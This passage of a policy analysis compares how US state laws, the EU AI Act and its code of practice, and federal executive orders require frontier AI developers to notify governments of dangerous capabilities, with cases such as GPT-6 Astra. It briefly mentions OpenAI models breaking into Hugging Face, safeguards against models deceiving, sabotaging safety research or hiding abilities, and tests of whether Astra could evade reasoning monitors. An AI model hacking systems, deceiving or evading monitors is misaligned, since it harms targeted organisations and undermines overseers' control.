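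The RAISE Act lets the office write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, including requiring developers to send it the frameworks themselves. Officials might be able to use this power to require a threshold notice without a new statute, though a company could object that the legislature did not intend a requirement so different from the Act's examples.

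The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. California's law has no such territorial limit, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. The Act also exempts universities and, unlike California's law, includes no whistleblower protections.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) combines New York's 72-hour deadline with California-style protections for employees. Developers report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. They send summaries of internal risk to the agency every quarter, or on another schedule if the agency agrees. As in California, the provision on passing reports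 to the federal government mentions incident reports but not the summaries.

Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register from that date and renew their registration annually. From 2028, they must also publish and follow a framework and undergo annual independent audits of their compliance. Latham & Watkins singles out the audits as the law's new element, since no other US law requires them of large frontier developers.

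The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. It gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor could find out, for example, if a developer skipped a test that its framework required before internal use of a model.

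But the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its framework, not whether a model is dangerous. It might find that a company followed every step of its procedure, even if other experts would reject the company's threshold determination. Audits happen once a year, and the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer's redactions still apply. The auditor could therefore know more about a threshold crossing than the state does.

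### The EU's notice about computing power

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, and its compute threshold is a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The preamble also counts computation spent generating synthetic training data, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by having a large model produce the data for a smaller one.

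Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they will often know before training starts. If a company decides on 1 March to train a model using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, with training due to end in September, it should notify the Commission by 15 March.

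This notice would come earlier than any voluntary threshold notice could, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. For the same reason, the developer could not report what the model will be able to do. The Commission would learn that a large model was coming, as it would for many others of similar size. If tests in October showed that this model could guide a novice through making a weapon, Article 52 would not require a second notice.

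The Commission has some discretion that California lacks. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In principle, officials could use this power to bring a small but dangerous model under the rules if they learned of it.

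The Act is aimed at companies that supply models in the EU. Its preamble says that the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that planned from the start to keep a model for internal research might therefore have no duty to notify the Commission.

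Once a model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition is much broader than California's, but it still covers only harm that has occurred.

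### What the Model Report discloses

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties in more detail than the AI Act does. A company that signs the code's Safety and Security chapter can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to satisfy the Commission in another way.

Signatories must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The framework must divide each systemic risk into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, be defined mainly in terms of capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far.

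That estimate could give officials more time than a notice of an actual crossing. If a company predicts in January that it will reach its next biological tier in the autumn, a health ministry has most of a year to prepare, assuming the AI Office tells it. But the estimate may be wrong, and the code does not require a separate notice when the crossing happens.

The AI Office should learn from a developer's Safety and Security Model Report that a model has crossed into a new tier, even though the code has no separate rule requiring developers to disclose this. Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory must document in the report its evaluations, its safeguards, and its detailed reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. It must base that judgement on the tiers in its framework, so it could hardly explain its reasons without revealing which tiers the model had reached, especially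 to officials who have the framework.

The Model Report is due by the time the company puts the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead, so the office may receive the full details about three weeks after customers get the model. A company that never releases the model in the EU doesn't have to submit a report.

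The code is stronger on discoveries made after release. If someone finds a prompting method that makes a model much more dangerous, the developer's reasons for accepting the risks may no longer hold. The developer must then update its report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. But under Anthropic's policy, the company might not report such a discovery about an existing public model until its next Risk Report, which could be months later.

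The code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

A signatory would have to report a serious theft of weights even if nobody was hurt, but SB 53 would not count the theft alone as an incident.

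Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to notify the Commission about large models and report serious incidents, but it has not promised to submit Model Reports. METR lists Mistral among the companies with no published framework, but by signing the code Mistral committed to giving one to the AI Office.

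The maximum fine under the AI Act is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

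| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue test for the main duties | More than $500 million | The same | The same | None |
| Notice based on compute | None | None | None | To the Commission, within two weeks |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
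| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Risks of internal use | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or as agreed | Every three months, or as agreed | No regular summary |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; also the Attorney General for incidents | AI Office |
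| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent allegation that a company had broken the law. It said OpenAI had departed from its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High for cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deployment.

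OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report released with the model, where it said the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, according to Fortune.

OpenAI had said publicly that the model triggered the High threshold, so the dispute was only about what the company then had to do. If the safety report only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI may have complied. But if the report narrowed the requirement, OpenAI arguably should have changed the framework itself and published a justification. SB 53 protects statements about compliance that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It has no such exception for the failure to comply, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework could still owe a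 penalty. The Midas Project could not test this in court, because only the Attorney General can sue.

The state's first major action against OpenAI came after the Hugging Face attack. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. California opened a formal investigation in September. At the start of October, the California Department of Justice announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

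Bonta sued on 16 November. He alleged that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The article describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which don't require the state to show that OpenAI broke its framework or missed a reporting deadline.

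The available remedies may help explain that choice. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the November suit, Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, the Associated Press reported. He also argued that the full extent of the violations was unknown because OpenAI had not been transparent. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and shared information with Bonta's office.

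OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked in August 2026 for it to be strengthened. One expert told Fortune that the change of position might help prevent a catastrophe, but could also hinder OpenAI's competitors and reassure regulators and investors after the attack. Two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

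## US federal reporting, from the 2023 order to voluntary review before release

AI developers had to report to the federal government for about a year before any of the state laws existed. President Joe Biden created this requirement with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked the order the day he returned to office in January 2025. In June 2026, Trump signed a narrower order, Executive Order 14409, which lets developers volunteer their models for government testing before release.

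### What developers had to report under the 2023 order

Biden's order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so (Federal Register, 2023). Its examples resemble the companies' capability thresholds and include making it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from accessing the dangerous ability. By comparison, Google DeepMind promises to inform governments only about "unmitigated" risks.

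Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of that.

Companies had to give the government continuing information about:

- models they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the training process from attack
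- who owned and held each model's weights, and how they guarded them
- how each model performed in red-teaming (tests in which people play the part of attackers), and what the company had done to reduce the risks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, or self-replication.

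A company had to report its test results even for a model it judged safe, because reporting did not depend on a threshold determination. The duty also covered models that the company did not release.

Biden based the 2023 order's reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act because an executive order alone cannot oblige private companies to report. The 1950 law lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence.

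### The proposed quarterly rule

On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024).

Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it was doing a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would reply with questions about the company's training plans, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to fix it. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October, so the government could learn about a large model months before training began.

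News of a dangerous ability could have taken longer to reach BIS. If a company answered BIS's questions on 15 May and discovered the next day that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, its next notice would be due on 15 July. If BIS sent new questions that day, the answers would be due on 14 August, 90 days after the discovery. Officials with doubts about an earlier answer could ask for clarification within seven days, but the proposal gave companies no faster way to volunteer an urgent finding.

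Because of the law it relied on, BIS presented the rule largely as a study of industry. It said arms manufacturers would want to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models were available, reliable and hard to hack. BIS also had an aim close to that of a threshold notice, which was to learn of dangerous abilities that foreign adversaries might use, so that the government could counteract them or ensure adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

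The burden would have been small for companies of this size. BIS thought between zero and fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds, and estimated that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For fifteen companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. The answers would not have been public, since the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

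Four months after BIS proposed the rule, Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports but did not repeal the Defense Production Act. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) still counts that Act as a way to force companies to hand over their models.

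### The 2026 order

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of his order on 21 May, with technology executives in the Oval Office, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). IAPP reported that the earlier version asked developers to submit models 90 days ahead. The version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

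The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to produce, among other things, a classified process for measuring AI models' skill at cyber operations and deciding how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

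The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access, and together they can choose "trusted partners" to get the model early and use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, government access can start up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to *other trusted partners*. News reports usually count the 30 days from public release, which may come later. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 30 September and to the public on 31 October, government testers could start on 31 August, two months before the public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered access for only a weekend would still be within the terms of the order. A company that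 intended to use a model only internally would have no release date to count back from.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer may therefore release a model without seeking permission, and the order sets no penalty for declining a review.

Some critics think the system is less voluntary than it looks. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, argued that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the label, because the NSA applies it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). That could happen to a model on public sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But unreleased models matter most to a government that wants early warning, and it is harder to see how the NSA could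 benchmark one without the developer's help, since the order gives it no power to demand the model.

The administration argues that cooperation gets the government what it needs without slowing companies down. A White House spokeswoman, quoted by IAPP, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Early access to a model could let that work start sooner.

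The Congressional Research Service agrees that review might catch problems earlier, but says it could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review period is too short. Collecting details of the most capable models on federal systems would also create an attractive target for spies.

### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The White House does not appear to have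 published the framework by early December.

According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of the reviews or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model. If another company had declined a review, the public might never have found out.

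A columnist for Semafor defended some of this secrecy. He argued that nobody yet knows how to certify that a model is safe, and that the framework is valuable mainly because it gives the government early warning of what is coming. If a new model reveals ways to attack or defend computer networks, he wrote, the government has good reason to keep them private.

That argument justifies hiding the tests and their results, but it is a weaker reason to hide what kind of model the government wants to see. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable, and points to export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests that officials could likewise keep their AI benchmarks secret but publish the general categories of ability that trigger a review, along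 with a simple screen based on computation or capability.

Publishing a precise score would let a developer train a model to fall just short of it, and would let a foreign intelligence service learn what the NSA finds alarming. A general description would reveal much less.

### How the government's threshold differs from the companies'

| | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14409 | Company frameworks |
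|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The president, then the Secretary of Commerce | The Director of the NSA | The company |
| What it measures | Computation, as a stand-in for dangerous abilities | Cyber capability | Capabilities, mainly in biology, AI research and, at some companies, cyber |
| Whether a developer can know in advance | Yes, from its training plans | Only by asking the government | It knows the wording, but not the test results |
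| What crossing it requires | Reports to the government | Nothing | Safeguards or an analysis of the risk |

Having the NSA set the threshold removes the conflict of interest in a company judging its own model, because the agency has no commercial stake in when a model is released. The NSA may also know which software flaws foreign hackers have already found, and so may be better able than a company to judge how much a model would help those hackers. It can apply a single standard to every developer. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but an Anthropic model could still be a covered frontier model.

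But the government's threshold covers fewer risks than most frameworks do. A model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist or automate AI research would not meet the order's definition unless it was also good at cyber operations. Biden's order also covered biological weapons and loss of human control, and its computing trigger would have applied to a large model regardless of its capabilities.

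Even within cyber, the review may not reach every developer. According to Semafor, Politico reported that it would focus on US companies' top products and exempt lower-cost software. A cheap model that was nearly as capable could then go unexamined.

The three systems also differ in how early a developer can tell whether a model will meet their criteria. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, and it can read the definitions in its own framework, but it can do neither with a classified benchmark. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's criteria, which are public. The developer can ask the government about a model it is still building, but under the order the agencies will share their assessments only "as appropriate". A developer that would rather not be covered also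 has a reason not to ask.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, before the framework was in place, the government used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Export controls are binding restrictions on the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Congressional Research Service links the suspension to advanced cyber capabilities.

De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. Customers such as universities, health systems and banks learned without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they depended on. She objects that there were no published criteria for the decision and no defined way to get the models back.

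There is a reasonable case for such a power. If a model already on sale turns out to be dangerously good at hacking, attackers could do a lot of damage in the weeks it might take to negotiate with the developer. A government that has ruled out licensing and made review optional needs some way to act in an emergency. But the need to act quickly doesn't explain why the government could not publish the standard it was applying or set a date for reconsidering.

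The suspension also shows that section 3(c) gives developers little protection. The clause limits what officials can do under that section of the order, but not their powers under other laws. A company can therefore release a model without permission, but the government can still force the company to withdraw it.

This could change what companies are willing to tell officials. Some may volunteer for review so that any objection comes before customers depend on the model. Others may disclose less, reasoning that a candid warning about a model's cyber abilities could lead to a suspension. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the episode affects companies' compliance. If companies come to expect punishment for reporting serious problems, officials who rely on voluntary disclosure will receive fewer such reports, and mostly from the companies whose problems are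 least serious.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a gentler reception. The company released it gradually over two weeks that summer, at first only to approved organisations. De Mooy, writing in early August, put their number at about 100 and noted that the criteria for choosing them had not been published.

Giving defenders a model before attackers can get it makes sense, because a hospital or water company with a two-week lead could search its own systems for flaws and repair some of them. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such tools. De Mooy objects to who gets early access to a leading model. That access is commercially valuable, and researchers and small firms have little chance of negotiating for it. She calls this industrial policy without accountability.

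She also argues that the GPT-5.6 release exposed gaps in the 30-day limit. Outsiders could not tell when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when they ended. She proposes letting developers release a model once the period expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

Both episodes happened while agencies were still writing the framework, so they are better evidence of how the government behaves without rules than of how it will behave under them. De Mooy describes a process with little legal basis beyond government pressure. She infers that companies probably decided resisting would be worse for them than complying. This is only an inference about their motives, but the government had just shown that it could shut down a competitor's models, and OpenAI would have had to take that into account.

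### Agreements to let government scientists test models

Civilian testing began before the NSA had a role. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the government's main body for this testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were to give NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer.

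Such agreements cover any major new model, while the 2026 order covers only those with strong cyber abilities. Scientists who tested a model early might therefore notice that it was dangerously good at biology. But the company might not tell them what it had concluded, and with less time they might miss abilities that its staff had found. The agreements also refer to public release, so they offer no obvious way to learn about a model that stays inside the company.

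The 2026 order gives NIST a minor part. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, while the Secretary of Commerce is to be consulted through NIST's director. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If so, other governments and independent researchers lost a source of information that did not come from the developers.

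### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of security incidents, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's voluntary commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an external auditor will independently assess it, and a committee of independent board members will oversee both.

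The accord adds no duty to notify the government. Under the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the internal teams and auditors report to the board committee. If an auditor found that a company had ignored signs of a dangerous ability, the directors would be told, but the accord would not require them to tell the government. The signatories say it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

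On 3 December, officials met the companies to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies said they would hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then. None of these milestones involves sending anything to the government.

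A duty to notify could still come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up in October to coordinate federal AI policy. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, said developers must tell the government when problems arise, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He added that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. After its first meeting, on 15 October, the group said it would develop ways for AI companies to provide "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

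Most of that list concerns things that have already gone wrong, so it resembles the states' incident reports. "Early warnings" and "other issues" could also cover a model that has crossed a capability threshold, if the group reads them that way. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, and Kupor's "must" describes what he expects of companies, with no penalty if they don't comply.

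The group also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of models, which would extend federal attention beyond the cyber risks in the June order. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group started a 120-day countdown when it adopted its charter at the October meeting, which would end in mid-February 2027.

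## Who is told, and when, as a model crosses a threshold

An invented example makes these promises and laws easier to compare. On day 0, an American developer tests an unreleased model and cannot rule out that it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. On day 30, the company gives most of its staff access to the model, and on day 120 it releases the model to the public with stronger safeguards. No one steals the weights, and the model causes no harm.

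The example also assumes that the year is 2027, so the New York and Illinois laws are in force. The company has more than $500 million in revenue, operates in both states, and has signed the EU's code of practice. It decided 180 days before day 0 to train the model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell it in Europe. It sends the three states a summary of its internal risks every 90 days, and the next one is due on day 60. It has also agreed to let government testers in Washington and London try the model from day 90, although no law requires this.

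### From the training plan to the public release

The European Commission hears first. The company must notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the EU's compute threshold, which means by day −166. The company can't say anything about biology in the notice because the model does not exist yet.

Whether the company must notify a government on day 0 depends on whose framework it follows. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it would have to notify the US government, because a model counted as over a threshold unless Anthropic could show it was safely below. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it would not have to notify any government. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments only if a model has reached a threshold and the risk is unmitigated. Here the company only suspects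 that the model has reached a threshold, and it has safeguards by the time it releases the model, so Google DeepMind's aim might never apply. The Seoul commitments encourage the company to share sensitive details with its home government "as appropriate", but they set no date.

When the company widens internal use on day 30, more people can misuse the model or help someone steal it. The wider use still doesn't trigger a notice about biology. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days, but only if the model brings much greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

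The public could still learn about a biological danger indirectly, depending on whether the model was also doing research by itself. Anthropic counts any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing those greater risks. If staff used the invented model that way from day 30, an analysis would be due by about day 60. The next Risk Report would also have to cover the model's weapons-related abilities, because each report covers every main threat for every model it includes. If staff used the same model only to answer questions, neither document would have to mention it.

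On day 60 the three states receive their summaries. By then the company should have assessed the risks of wide internal use, but it decides how much detail to include and could leave out the biological danger on the grounds that it is a risk of theft rather than of internal use. The date also depends partly on chance. If the company had sent a summary on day 29, just before finishing its assessment, the next would be due on day 119, the day before the release.

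From day 90, government scientists can run their own tests and may find the biological ability themselves, but the company doesn't have to tell them what it concluded on day 0. On day 120, the EU's AI Office receives the Model Report, and everyone else can read the system card.

| Who is told | Day | Through what | What they learn about the biological threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | −166 | Notice about computation | Nothing, only that a large model is coming |
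| A US government entity | Any day from 0 | Anthropic's old clause, if it still applied | That a model needs stronger protection, with no reason required |
| California, New York and Illinois | 60 | Summaries of internal risk | Whatever the company chooses to include |
| US and UK government testers | From 90 | Voluntary access | Their own results, perhaps not the company's conclusion |
| EU AI Office | 120, or about 141 with an extension | Model Report | The tier reached, the test results and the reasons for release |
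| All other agencies and governments | 120 | System card | The company's conclusion, with redactions |
| Nobody | – | Incident laws, Google DeepMind's promise, Executive Order 14409 | – |

### The gaps in the timeline

In this example, the company has doubts on day 0, but no government is certain to learn of them before day 120.

- No deadline for telling a government runs from day 0. Anthropic's old clause applied from that day, but a message on day 120 would have satisfied it. The laws count from a release, a date in the calendar, a quantity of computation or an incident.
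- Anthropic's 30-day deadline does run from a company's own finding about an unreleased model, but it leaves out biological weapons. That is the risk for which Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections.
- The incident laws require no report in 120 days because nothing goes wrong. Even a theft of the weights on day 45 would not require a report to California unless it led to injury or death.
- Compute rules apply regardless of capability. A model of the same size with no skill in biology would produce the same notice on day −166. A model with the same dangerous ability but trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would produce no notice, and would also fall outside the state laws. Unless the Commission designated it as a systemic risk, every disclosure in the table that rests on those laws or the EU code would disappear.
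- Most of the detailed disclosures depend on a release. If the company cancels the release on day 119, it owes the AI Office no Model Report and the public no system card. The states' summaries would then be the only required documents that might mention biology.
- The people who hear early are not the ones who would prepare for an outbreak. They are a European regulator, state emergency managers and an office in New York's financial services department. New York's office may pass a summary to other agencies, but California's law does not clearly allow its office to do so. A health ministry may have to wait for the system card.

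### The same dates with a cyber threshold

Suppose instead that on day 0 the company cannot rule out that its model could break into well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI would have to consider whether the model was Critical, and Google DeepMind would have to consider whether the model had reached the company's cyber threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so under its policy there might be no day 0. Its old clause was broader and would have applied if Anthropic had decided the model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

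The biggest change is in the federal government's role. Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capability, so the company could now ask the government on day 0 whether its model is covered. If it planned to give the model to trusted partners such as banks on day 90, the government could get access from day 60, a month before the testers did in the biological example. The National Security Agency (NSA) would also reach its own conclusion. All of this is voluntary, so the company could still wait until day 120.

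The state summaries would probably become more informative. A company can describe a biological danger as one that arises if the model is stolen, but a model that can hack by itself is dangerous whenever staff use it, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The company would find it hard to leave that danger out of a summary about internal use. However, a model that only made human hackers much faster might meet OpenAI's definition of High and still not appear in a summary, because the states count only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

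The European Commission would still receive its notice about computation on day −166, and the AI Office would still receive its report at release.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Astra model is a real case similar to the cyber version. Day 0 was the evening of 6 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded from a few days of evaluations that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day, and in a later post it dated the determination to 7 August.

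The Trump administration learned of the delay at about the same time as the public. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published the same day, quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. It is unclear from the statement which agency OpenAI told, whether it did so before the public announcement, or whether it included any test results.

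The official's word "voluntarily" seems right. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards but did not require the company to tell the government, and neither did the June order. The federal review process was only days old. Officials had briefed selected companies that week, but Axios reported that companies still had questions about how to engage with the government, how long a review would take and who would have access to the models.

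On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. Under a promise to notify officials when a model "reaches" a threshold, officials would have heard two days before the release. They actually heard 27 days before it, when OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra met the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | What governments could learn | Owed or volunteered |
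|---|---|---|
| By 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capability and is delaying the release | Volunteered |
| 18 August | OpenAI has paused some training and tightened its controls | Volunteered |
| Before release, exact dates not public | Results of tests by government bodies | Volunteered |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Volunteered |
| 3 September | Test results and safeguards, in the system card | A public report is owed under California law |
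| Confidential | Summaries to California; a Model Report to the AI Office if Astra is sold in the EU | Owed |

The law required OpenAI to publish a report at release, and the system card could serve as one. OpenAI's other required filings are confidential, so the public can't tell how much governments learned from them. OpenAI may have sent California a detailed summary in the summer, or one that barely mentioned Astra.

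Government testing is only slightly better documented. Sam Altman called the federal review of Astra "productive", CBS News reported, but the government has not published its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Astra before its release and tested how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI had limited time and could not complete the tests in which Astra worked as an agent, so it was less certain whether the model could evade monitors in practice.

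Even with access to Astra, an agency might not have reached OpenAI's conclusion that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a hardened browser to attack, supervising it for safety but offering no ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a version that lacked some production protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. An agency with only results like Irregular's could reasonably have rated Astra High, so it would have needed OpenAI's evidence as well as access to the model.

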